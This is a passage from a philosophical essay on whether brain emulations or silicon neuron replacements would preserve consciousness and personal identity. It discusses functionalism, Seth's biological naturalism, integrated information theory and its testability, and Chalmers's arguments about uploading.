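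Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, objects that behaviour can itself be described in more or less detail. Two systems may both raise an arm when asked, but one may raise it a millimetre higher or a millisecond later. In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he says there is no good answer to how closely a "perfect" duplicate must match a brain's timing. Functional similarity comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a level of detail and defend the choice.

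At any level, organisation includes what the system would have done with different inputs, so a recording of normal activity is not enough to show that the organisation has survived. Gidon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activates both inputs and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activates one input and makes only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light. They then used the recording as the target for a simulated voltage clamp, which monitors a neuron and injects current whenever its voltage departs from the target.

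Under red light, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current. The activity was exactly the same as with the clamp switched off, but the network could no longer respond differently to another colour.

Gidon and colleagues consider this a paradox for the view that computation produces consciousness. On that view, experience should change because the computation has changed, yet the neurons are doing just what they did before. A functionalist can reply that the clamp is a real physical change, because it would intervene if the light changed. This reply is consistent, but it means accepting that an idle device can affect experience. Either way, a functionalist test has to vary the inputs and check how the upload responds, because a replay could match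 any recording.

### Replacing a single neuron

The simplest chip designed to replace a neuron would receive spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and produce its own at the right times. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that neurons do much more than this, and that every extra function narrows the range of materials that a working replacement could be made from.

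Some of a neuron's branches produce local spikes and release transmitter nearby, often without affecting the cell body, so a chip that matched only the neuron's main output would miss this activity. The neuron also responds to neuromodulators such as dopamine, which act over large areas of the brain. Nitric oxide is even harder to deal with because it passes through cell membranes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses Cao's example in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 2025) and says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.

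Other functions are slower. A neuron's gene expression helps determine which receptors it has, and so how it will respond in future. Cao notes that neurons grown in a dish have unusual mixtures of receptors because they encounter different growth factors. Neurons also exchange signals with glial cells, including astrocytes, which help regulate synapses. In fruit flies, astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

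Neurons also contribute to electrical rhythms that extend across the brain. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of these rhythms with signals between individual cells. He cites work in which Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity normally matched its flicker more closely. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the flies' brains synchronised with its flicker instead. This is good evidence of a link between the rhythms and attention, but much weaker evidence of a link with experience. It also doesn't show that only living cells could produce the rhythms.

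Finally, a neuron has to keep itself alive, and this may affect even its spikes. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which suggests that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds to remove, so to fire at the same times as the neuron, it would have to calculate how much the neuron would have built up.

The table applies four positions to this neuron. "Effects only" means that the replacement can work differently inside if it affects the rest of the system in the same way, at the level of detail relevant to that position.

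| What the neuron does | Workspace functionalism | Neuron-level functionalism | Fine-grained functionalism | Living-material view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends spikes | Effects only | Essential | Essential, with precise timing | Essential, but not enough |
| Responds to neuromodulators and nitric oxide | Effects only | Essential if it changes signalling | Essential | Essential, but not enough |
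| Changes its gene expression | Effects only | Effects only | Essential | Essential |
| Exchanges signals with glia | Effects only | Effects only | Essential | Essential |
| Contributes to electric fields | Effects only | Effects only | Probably essential | Possibly essential |
| Maintains itself through metabolism | Not essential | Effects only | Essential where it shapes function | Essential in itself |

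Godfrey-Smith's view is closest to the fine-grained column, and Seth's is closest to the last column. Searle's view does not fit in the table because he does not say which of the brain's causal powers produce experience.

A chip that simulated all of this chemistry might be impossible to build. Cao points to the enormous computing resources needed to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022) argues that the material of a mind matters because processing information always uses energy. These limits are a bigger problem for gradual replacement than for scan-and-copy, because a chip inside a living brain has to fit into a tiny space and work as fast as the neurons around it. A complete emulation could run slowly on a very large computer, with a simulated body slowed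 down to match.

### No duplicate, or a duplicate without experience

People often confuse two biological objections to silicon brains. Godfrey-Smith and Cao hold that no silicon part could do everything a neuron does. Searle holds that a system could do everything a conscious person does and still have no experience.

The first objection is compatible with functionalism. Godfrey-Smith says his view can be stated as a kind of functionalism in which the fine details of living systems matter more than people usually suppose. He disagrees with Searle's claim that a computer only simulates thinking, and holds that a computer's information processing is genuine but different from a brain's. Cao notes that her argument is compatible with organisational invariance, which does not require that anything other than a neuron could do a neuron's job.

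The second objection would remain even if engineers built a perfect chip. Ned Block lists several neural mechanisms that silicon might be unable to reproduce, but he is willing to assume that the replacement works. He still thinks that concluding experience would stay the same begs the question, because the dispute is about whether experience depends on the material.

Functional tests can provide evidence for or against the first objection. Engineers could give a neuron and a chip the same inputs and compare what they do. If every chip failed to match the neuron, and physics explained why, this would be good evidence that silicon cannot do a neuron's job. A match at the agreed level of detail would be evidence against the objection.

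No functional test could confirm the second objection, because a functional duplicate passes every such test by definition. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of experience after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it has experience) / P(pass if it has none)

A functional duplicate is certain to pass the tests whether or not it has experience, so passing them doesn't change the odds that it does. Someone who began by thinking experience was as likely as not would still think so after the duplicate had passed a million tests. The tests cannot refute Searle's view either, so the case for or against it must rest on other grounds, such as Chalmers's arguments about mistaken judgements.

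The first objection is trivially true if a duplicate has to be exact, since even a single neuron doesn't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. According to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers defends the replacement argument by saying that random noise makes a neuron's response vary within a band, so a replacement only needs to give a response somewhere in that band. Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is part of how living systems function, that neurons' own activity constantly changes them, and that small differences add up.

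Chips that each respond within a neuron's normal range might still change the timing of a signal that passes through many of them. Suppose a neuron takes 10 milliseconds to respond on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, while a chip always takes 10.9 milliseconds, well within the neuron's normal range. A signal that passes through a hundred such neurons, each varying independently, takes 1,000 milliseconds, give or take about 10, but one that passes through a hundred chips takes 1,090 milliseconds. A good replacement therefore has to match the neuron's average, its variability and the way it changes with use. Engineers could test whether a chip meets this standard, though it is demanding.

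Godfrey-Smith thinks that such differences also undermine the fading qualia argument, because a half-silicon patient would not be a functional duplicate. But how much they undermine it depends on their size. If the patient speaks a few milliseconds late and still sincerely complains of a throbbing headache, it is almost as strange to suppose that the patient feels only a twinge as it would be with an exact duplicate. If the differences grow until the patient calls the headache mild, ordinary questions will be enough to detect the change. Godfrey-Smith therefore gives a good reason to doubt that experience would stay exactly the same, but less reason to expect a large loss that nobody notices.

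### Seth's case for living brains

Seth argues first that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Programmers can ignore a computer's transistors because engineers design hardware so that its details don't affect the software. Brains did not evolve with this separation. Borrowing a term that Cao also uses, Seth says the brain's functions are "generatively entrenched" in its biology, meaning they depend on one another and on the cells' chemistry in many ways.

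Researchers could partly test this idea. Seth describes a property called informational closure, which a high-level description of a system has if knowing the lower-level details would not improve its predictions. Let V be the high-level state, such as the pattern of spikes across a brain, and let X be the full low-level state, including the chemistry. The description is closed if

I(V at the next moment; X now | V now) = 0

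This means that once someone knows V, learning X tells them nothing more about what V will do next. Properly working computers have this property by design, but Seth thinks brains may at least partly lack it. If spike patterns are not closed, an emulation that copies only spikes would leave out something that affects them. If they are closed, the emulation could in principle predict the brain's spikes, but we still wouldn't know whether spikes are enough for experience.

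Seth also distinguishes simulating something from producing it, since a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, replies that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Seth accepts that simulating a computation can be enough to perform it. The disagreement is about whether experience is more like addition or digestion, and neither example settles that.

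Seth's positive argument connects experience to staying alive. He believes that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods may depend on these predictions. Every cell, including every neuron, must also keep itself alive, so he sees no clear point where the mind's processes end and mere hardware begins.

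Living cells are "autopoietic", meaning they continually rebuild their own parts and the boundary between them and their surroundings. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but not itself. Seth connects cells to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical account in which living things persist by minimising a quantity that can, under certain assumptions, be interpreted as prediction error. He acknowledges that the principle's larger claims are controversial. He concludes that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and presents this view to a general audience in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Noema magazine, 2026), which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition.

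The weak and strong versions of this view call for different tests. On the weak version, consciousness depends on functions that perhaps only living systems can carry out, such as those involving continuous fields or very precise timing. Engineers could check whether a replacement carries them out. On the strong version, which Seth favours, the living material itself matters, so engineers would have to check whether the new parts metabolise and maintain themselves. Hébert's grafts of living neurons would pass this test, and an ordinary silicon chip would fail however well it imitated a neuron's signals.

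Seth does not claim that life must be based on carbon. He allows that seemingly intrinsic properties of living material might turn out to be functions at a finer level. If so, even the strong version could become a claim about function, and a sufficiently detailed functional test would provide evidence for or against it. This makes his view more open to evidence than Searle's.

The step from life to experience is the least secure part of the argument. Seth gives reasons to think that prediction in animals serves survival, but it doesn't follow that experience would stop if the same predictions continued in a system that did not maintain itself. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Steam-engine naturalism* also rejects Seth's use of predictive processing and the free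 energy principle to rule out artificial consciousness. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) raises a related objection to Godfrey-Smith, that metabolism is too modular to explain experience in the way Godfrey-Smith hopes.

In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Schilling and Krauss (2026) defend the functionalist account, arguing that consciousness depends on a continuous loop between a cognitive system, a body and an environment, any of which could be artificial or simulated. Verifying that an upload is conscious would then mean checking its connection to a body as well as its emulated brain. Schilling and Krauss say that researchers have found no biological process that is uniquely necessary for consciousness. They add that experts disagree about what life is, so anyone who ties consciousness to life still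 has to specify which features of life matter.

The second point is a fair challenge to Seth, though he names some candidates, such as metabolism and autopoiesis. The first point is less persuasive. Every system people agree is conscious is also alive, as Seth notes, so nobody has been able to observe what happens to consciousness when the biology is missing. Schilling and Krauss also cite existing neural implants, but these leave nearly all of the brain in place.

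### Consciousness in unfamiliar materials

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, defend consciousness in other materials without relying on neuron replacement. They agree with Cao and Godfrey-Smith that a silicon chip probably could not reproduce everything a neuron does. Their argument, which develops Schwitzgebel's point about aliens, has three premises:

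1. At least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. A thousand such species would be only one per billion galaxies, whereas the median estimate in a recent survey of the scientific literature was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Pober and Schwitzgebel support their second premise with research into alternative biochemistries. For example, silicon can form many more stable compounds in sulphuric acid than in water, so life in the acid might use carbon chains with silicon in many of the roles that oxygen or nitrogen plays on Earth.

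The third premise rests on a "Copernican" principle, which *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) defends without relying on a particular theory of consciousness. The principle is that people should assume humans are not specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings, just as astronomers assume that Earth has no special place in the universe. If only 2 percent of behaviourally sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be remarkably lucky to be among them. If 20 percent of 1,000 such species were conscious, it would be surprising if all 200 were made of the same materials as humans.

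This is a good argument against the view that only Earth's biochemistry can support experience, if one accepts the estimate of how common such species are. It is less helpful for uploading, because all the aliens in the argument are alive and evolved naturally, so Seth could accept the conclusion. Pober and Schwitzgebel also grant that *humanlike* consciousness may require biology very much like a human's. If it does, a silicon upload might have some experience, but not the same kind as the original person's.

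Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks people should assume a material cannot support consciousness until they have a reason to think it can, and that the Copernican argument gives no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once people accept that other materials can support consciousness, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

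### A reply from outside physicalism

Non-physicalists disagree about what a replacement must preserve. Chalmers thinks that the laws of nature connect experience to functional organisation. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica defend a different non-physicalist position, which they call Biological Idealism. They hold that experience is fundamental and that a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. On this view, a silicon brain could reproduce all of a person's functions without being conscious.

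Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that neuroscience has not established that experience is independent of its material. But their claim that every subject must have a living body is no better established, and they accept that empirical data alone cannot determine which metaphysical view is correct. They also use "consciousness" unusually broadly, to include the basic process of being a living subject, which continues even in dreamless sleep. A lifeless upload would lack consciousness in this sense, but that would show that it felt nothing when it reported a headache only if feelings are impossible without this process.

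Gradual replacement raises a further difficulty for this view. A patient with an entirely silicon brain could still have a living heart, lungs and skin, so its defenders would need to explain which parts of a person have to be alive.

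## Integrated information theory and the limits of evidence from reports

Integrated information theory (IIT) conflicts with functionalism about emulations and with biological naturalism about artificial brains. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who developed it, holds that experience belongs to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. An emulation on an ordinary computer could therefore behave exactly like the original person and feel nothing, while a silicon machine wired like the brain could have the person's experiences. If this is right, checking whether experience was preserved would require examining the hardware, because both machines would give the same answers about what they feel.

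### What integrated information measures

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from features that they think every possible experience has. An experience exists for the subject who has it, is specific and structured, and forms a single whole with definite borders. Someone looking at a bedroom sees the left and right sides as one scene, which doesn't include what is behind their head. They then look for a physical system with matching features, whose parts affect one another in specific ways and as a whole. They claim that the structure of these causes and effects accounts for everything about the experience, including its colours and sounds.

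The theory's main quantity is Φ (phi). A system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. Φ measures how much of this structure would be lost if one treated the system as separate parts. Two switches that control separate lamps have a Φ of zero as a pair, because neither affects the other.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares two networks, each with six on-off units. Φ is 0.48 "ibits" (the theory's unit) in the network where signals travel mostly in one direction, and 11,452 ibits in the network with dense feedback.

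This definition does not mention living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch think an electronic device with the brain's connections and dynamics would be conscious, but an emulation on a von Neumann computer would not. Nearly all computers have this design, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in sequence.

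IIT's implications for a brain with one digital chip for each neuron are less clear. Tononi and Boly require the units of a conscious system to be integrated wholes themselves. A chip that worked like a small von Neumann computer might not qualify, even if it had the same connections as the neuron it replaced. Engineers who accepted IIT would therefore have to check the inside of each chip as well as the wiring between chips.

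### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of very simple systems in which one, a basic computer, simulates the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that in one pair, the simulated system, PQRS, has four on-off units connected by feedback and a Φ of 391.25 ibits. The computer has 117 units and always produces the same output as PQRS, but its Φ is less than 6 ibits.

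The computer has low Φ because it "disintegrates", in Tononi and Boly's word, into many small modules. Each module has a trivial causal structure, which stays largely the same whatever the computer simulates. Tononi and Boly say this result holds for computers of any size. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour without reproducing the person's experience, possibly even if it simulated the neurons in the person's brain.

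This calculation assumes that IIT is true, so it can't by itself show that computers lack experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that the computer and PQRS produce the same outputs by different algorithms, so a functionalist who thinks that internal organisation matters can agree that the two systems might differ in experience. The claim about simulating neurons does conflict with organisational invariance, because a neuron-by-neuron emulation is supposed to keep the brain's organisation.

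Engineers could not check whether an upload preserves consciousness by calculating Φ for it and the original brain, because a large conscious system has too many causal relations to calculate it. Tononi and Boly describe the number as "hyper-astronomical". At best, engineers could compare the hardware's physical connections and dynamics with the brain's, and use IIT to judge which differences were important.

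### Tononi's digital twin

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines tiny devices replacing Tononi's neurons one at a time without his knowledge. As in Chalmers's variant, an outside computer does the processing. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it simulates the connection too. The physical feedback loops in Tononi's head gradually disappear, and according to his theory, his experience should fade with them.

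Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so he defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Someone then shows him a scan of his head, which reveals that his neurons are inactive and that a computer is producing everything he says. He can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or accept that a digital simulation can be conscious. Shanahan dismisses the first option as unreasonable and thinks the second is very unlikely, since Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one fact they are certain of. So the twin will have to drop his objection to functionalism, and the original Tononi will have to say that the twin is wrong about being conscious.

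A supporter of IIT can accept this, just as an opponent of organisational invariance can accept that Chalmers's Robot is wrong. Shanahan has a better argument, about how people know they are conscious. Nobody measures the Φ of their own brain before saying they have experiences. Tononi and his twin both say they are conscious because of matching chains of cause and effect, and in Shanahan's view Φ plays no part in either chain. If so, it is hard to see why Tononi's claim is any better justified than the twin's.

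Tononi and Boly would say that Φ does play a part. They hold that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so a person's experiences, not their neurons, cause their decisions. On this view, Tononi speaks because of his experience and the twin does not. This gives supporters a way to treat the two claims differently, but it relies on the theory in dispute, and a doctor who questioned both men would hear the same answers.

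Shanahan also asks whether a supporter of IIT would accept $10,000 to be turned into a digital twin, tortured, and then restored to biological neurons with no memory of the torture. He doubts that anyone would. But even someone who thought IIT was very probably true could reasonably refuse, because a small chance of real torture is a good reason to turn down $10,000. People would need to be very confident in the theory before relying on it for such a choice, or for a decision about whether to upload.

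### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues argued that the mismatch between reports and causal structure makes IIT impossible to test. Their unfolding argument has five steps:

1. Researchers cannot observe another system's experience, so they infer it from reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
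3. According to IIT, the network with feedback can have a Φ above zero, but the network without feedback has a Φ of exactly zero.
4. IIT therefore implies that one network can be conscious and the other cannot, although they give identical reports.
5. No experiment that relies on reports can show whether this is true.

To see how unfolding works, suppose a device must indicate whether a lamp flashed an odd number of times in three seconds, with at most one flash per second. A device with feedback could use one unit that stores its own state and reverses it at every flash. The unfolded version has three units in a row, one for each second. Each unit passes its result to the next, so no signal returns to an earlier unit. Both devices give the right answer for all eight possible sequences of flashes.

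The unfolded device needs another unit for every extra second, so an unfolded human brain would be enormous. However, the argument only requires such a system to be possible. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) targets any "causal structure theory", meaning one on which experience depends on a particular causal structure, regardless of the system's outward behaviour.

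### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem isn't specific to IIT. Their substitution argument concerns any theory that uses measurements of a system's internal workings to predict its experience:

1. An experimenter collects two kinds of data from a system: internal data, such as a brain scan, and report data, such as a button press.
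2. The theory gives a predicted experience from the internal data, and the experimenter infers an experience from the report.
3. If the prediction and the inference are incompatible, at least one of them is wrong.
4. Suppose that the theory gives incompatible predictions for some different sets of internal data, and that internal data can vary freely while reports stay the same.
5. Then for any report, there are two possible systems that both give it, but for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences.
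6. The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems, so at least one of the theory's predictions conflicts with the inference.

Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is mistaken. Suppose a person and a computer both report seeing a green light, and IIT implies that only the person sees anything. An experimenter who trusts both reports has to reject IIT, while one who trusts IIT has to reject the computer's report. Asking the computer more questions could not show which experimenter was right.

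Most sciences avoid this problem by having two independent measurements. Kleiner and Hoel give the example of temperature, which a physicist can measure with a thermometer and also predict from the motion of molecules. Researchers have no such independent measurement of experience, because brain scans and spoken reports both record what the physical system does.

If a theory defined experience as whatever a system can report, its predictions could never conflict with a report, so no experiment could count against it. Kleiner and Hoel think this arguably applies to global workspace theory.

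Other functionalist theories face the original problem. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that every program has a substitute that computes the same function, and that a theory that treats the two differently is open to the same objection. For example, comparing the two programs' outputs could not support a functionalist's view that a neuron-level emulation is conscious but that a program producing the same outputs in another way is not.

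*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that a change in internal data can falsify a theory only if it also changes the theory's prediction. Making an upload's chips from a different semiconductor would change many internal measurements, but a functionalist would still predict the same experience. This reply protects only theories that predict the same experience for all systems that give the same reports.

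### Testing the theory in people first

Tononi and Boly, who support IIT, say that researchers should first test the theory in adult humans, who know their own experience directly. The cerebellum is extremely complex and has many connections to the cortex, but it seems to contribute nothing to experience. Consciousness also disappears in dreamless sleep and returns in dreams. Tononi and Boly argue that IIT explains these facts by how brain regions are connected and how they are working at the time. If it explains them well, researchers can cautiously extend it to animals and machines, where similarity to humans is a poor guide.

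This is a reasonable way to use a scientific theory, and it undermines the strongest reading of the substitution argument. Reports could be reliable in people and unreliable in computers, so a computer's report need not refute a theory that human evidence supports. Kleiner and Hoel object that this protects the theory too much, because if an animal acted as though it were in pain when the theory predicted no pain, supporters could ignore its behavior. They add that even in people, experimenters might be able to change the internal data without changing the report, for example by stimulating the brain. They also say that the general features of experience are compatible with more than one set of physical requirements, so introspection alone cannot establish IIT.

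For uploading, the main difficulty is that causal structure and functional organisation usually change together in a living brain. A drug that stops parts of the cortex from influencing one another also changes what the person can do. Experiments on people can count against specific predictions of IIT or its rivals. But if two theories agree about every human brain and differ only about computers, these experiments cannot favour either. Researchers would then have to judge which theory explains more with fewer assumptions, and they could reasonably disagree.

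### Replaying a whole brain

The five-neuron network that Gidon and colleagues simulated in 2025 was a small version of an earlier thought experiment about a whole brain. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine a participant who presses a button when she consciously sees a green light. Researchers record every spike from every neuron in her brain, and then change the brain in three steps:

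1. They play the recording back into the same neurons, using a voltage clamp on each one to override all other influences. Every neuron fires just as it did before, but now the equipment causes each spike. The participant presses the button again because the equipment is driving her motor neurons too.
2. They use light to block the receptors at every synapse in her brain, so that no neuron can affect another. The replay continues and the firing stays the same.
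3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and keep it alive outside her head, while the replay continues in both pieces of the brain. More cuts would eventually leave single neurons scattered over a wide area, all firing on schedule.

After each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the participant still experiences green. Supporters of IIT should say that she loses consciousness at step 1, since her neurons no longer affect one another's firing. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field allow consciousness to survive until step 3, when surgery changes the field. Gidon and colleagues think several other theories, including global workspace theory, do not rule out experience even in the scattered brain. Supporters of those theories could add a requirement that the neurons influence one another, but they would need a reason for it beyond avoiding a strange conclusion.

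As Gidon and colleagues point out, the replay is the reverse of Pylyshyn's chips, which preserve the causal relations between neurons but remove the biological material. The first two steps of the replay remove the causal relations and keep the material. An emulation on an ordinary computer changes both, at least according to IIT. Someone who thinks the participant still sees green at step 1 has a reason to reject IIT, but may still think a silicon brain would feel nothing.

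The replay also creates a problem for people who compare consciousness to digestion. If researchers recorded and replayed a stomach's muscle contractions and enzyme secretions, the stomach would still digest food. If replaying a brain's activity did not produce experience, experience would differ from digestion in this respect. A supporter of IIT can accept that difference because, according to IIT, experience is a structure of causes and effects rather than something the brain produces.

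Running the experiment would not settle the question. The participant's button press is part of the recording, so it would happen even if she felt nothing. After the researchers switched off the equipment, she would probably remember seeing green if the replayed spikes had left the usual traces in her synapses at step 1. Her memory would be no better evidence than the button press, because the same spikes would have produced both.

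Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual prostheses might provide clues. These implants stimulate the visual cortex with electrodes and can make blind people see spots of light. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then directly controlling more and more neurons might eventually weaken a patient's vision instead of improving it. A patient's report of weaker vision would be interesting, but crude stimulation could also explain it.

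### What a report of "no change" is worth

A calculation shows how the value of a report depends on the replacement. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that, before asking the patient anything, an investigator thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the procedure preserved experience. The patient then says that nothing has changed. By Bayes' rule, with a prior of 0.5, the new probability is

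P(preserved | "no change") = a / (a + b)

where a is the probability of hearing "no change" if experience was preserved, and b is the probability of hearing it if experience was lost.

| Assumption about the replacement | a | b | Probability that experience was preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It guarantees the same report either way | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Losing experience would disturb the report 40 percent of the time | 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
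| As above, but a replacement that preserves experience also disturbs the report 20 percent of the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.571 |

The top row describes an exact functional duplicate. It would pass every functional test, including saying "no change", whether or not experience was preserved, so its report leaves the estimate at 0.5. Perfecting the engineering makes this problem worse, because it removes every way a loss of experience could affect what the patient says.

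With an inexact replacement, the report can provide some evidence. In the middle row, a patient who had lost experience would have a 40 percent chance of saying that something was wrong, so "no change" is mildly reassuring. Five independent answers of "no change" would raise the probability that experience was preserved to about 0.93. Repeated answers from one patient provide less evidence because they are not independent, and a fault in the replacement that hides the loss once will probably hide it again.

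The bottom row allows for replacements that disturb reports without affecting experience. A patient might say that colours looked washed out because a chip had damaged their memory of earlier colours, or changed how they judged or described what they saw. On these numbers, even if the patient reported a change, there would be a one in three chance that experience had been preserved. A report of no change is ambiguous too, because a single fault could both dull experience and impair the patient's ability to notice.

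Nobody knows how often losing conscious experience would change what a patient reports. To estimate this, researchers would need a group of patients who had definitely lost experience, including some who still insisted that nothing had changed. They could not identify these patients by asking them, so they would have to rely on a theory of consciousness.

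## Whether the same person continues

Even if researchers agreed on a theory of consciousness, and it implied that an upload had the same kind of experience as the original person, her family could still ask whether the upload was her or a stranger with her memories. Chalmers calls the belief that an upload is the same person the optimistic view, and the belief that it is someone else the pessimistic view. On the pessimistic view, a patient who undergoes destructive scan-and-copy dies during the procedure, even if the upload is content afterwards.

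### Why the upload's memories cannot settle it

Suppose technicians scan a woman called Ana on Monday, destroying her brain, and start the upload on Tuesday. The upload remembers the waiting room, recognises Ana's sister and says that it is Ana. It would say this whether Ana survived or died and the upload is a new person, because it would have the same memories in either case.

A copy of Ana would also be making a much more ordinary mistake than Joe, the half-silicon patient in the fading qualia argument. It could be right about everything it was experiencing and wrong only about its past, because technicians had built its memories to match hers. So even if Chalmers is right that conscious beings rarely misjudge their present experience, his principle does not help settle whether Ana survived.

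*The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) suggests that identity consists in a person's present memory of being that person and does not require an unbroken history. On this theory, the upload's memories are enough to make it Ana. But someone who rejects the theory can accept every fact about those memories and still say that Ana is dead.

### Three accounts of personal identity

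On a biological account, a person lasts as long as their brain or living body does. Its supporters usually deny that anyone survives uploading. However, Weber (2025) points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that if the living body is what counts, a patient could survive having their brain gradually replaced, because the rest of the body stays alive.

On a psychological account, a person continues if their later memories and other mental states depend on earlier ones in the right way. Supporters of this account tend to think people could survive either procedure, provided the upload is conscious.

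On a closest-continuer account, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. So an upload is the same person if the original brain no longer exists, but not if the original is still alive.

Chalmers leans towards the psychological account but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He gives an argument for each side.

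### When the original survives

The pessimistic argument begins with a nondestructive scan of a man called Dave. Afterwards there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, the upload. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because BioDave is Dave. The argument continues:

1. After nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave after destructive uploading.
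3. Therefore DigiDave is not Dave after destructive uploading.

Step 2 is plausible because DigiDave himself can be exactly alike in both cases. Closest-continuer theorists reject this step, but they then have to say that DigiDave's identity depends on what happened to a body in another room.

An optimist could instead reject step 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they are the same person, even though one may have a toothache while the other does not.

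Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that Dave has branched. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which the two halves of a person's brain go on working in separate bodies. Parfit thought that neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, but that the original is related to both in the way that matters for survival. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves open which of them owns the original's property. Interviews would not settle that, since both would remember acquiring it.

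In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement can raise the same duplication problem as scan-and-copy, because a replacement procedure could also produce a duplicate while leaving the biological brain unharmed. They too favour branching, in which each branch has an equal claim to be the original person's successor.

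### A hundred months of replacement

In his optimistic argument, Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. After 100 months no neurons remain. If Dave survives each month's operation, he survives them all. Anyone who denies that he survives seems to have to say that one of the operations killed him and, if the surgeons replaced one neuron at a time, that replacing a single neuron killed him.

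A pessimist can answer that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave dies slowly and no single operation kills him. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone. He also supposes that Dave is awake throughout. If no small replacement interrupts Dave's consciousness, a single stream of consciousness runs from the first operation to the last, and Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to think that Dave is still there. This step assumes that silicon preserves experience, so a biological naturalist would reject it before considering the question of identity.

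Chalmers then considers faster replacement. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The fastest version replaces the whole brain at once, which is a form of destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the partly replaced brains are needed to preserve Dave's identity from one stage to the next. Similarly, a ship seems to remain the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new ship.

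The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is unsound. Chalmers does not claim to know which. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he is sure that it is the safest kind.

### From slow replacement to copying

Wiley and Koene think this preference for gradual replacement is a mistake. To make the comparison fair, they assume both procedures work perfectly and produce the same object, a network of artificial neurons identical "down to the last atom". They then connect the two through an imaginary third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which devices like those in Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron variant take over from all the neurons at once.

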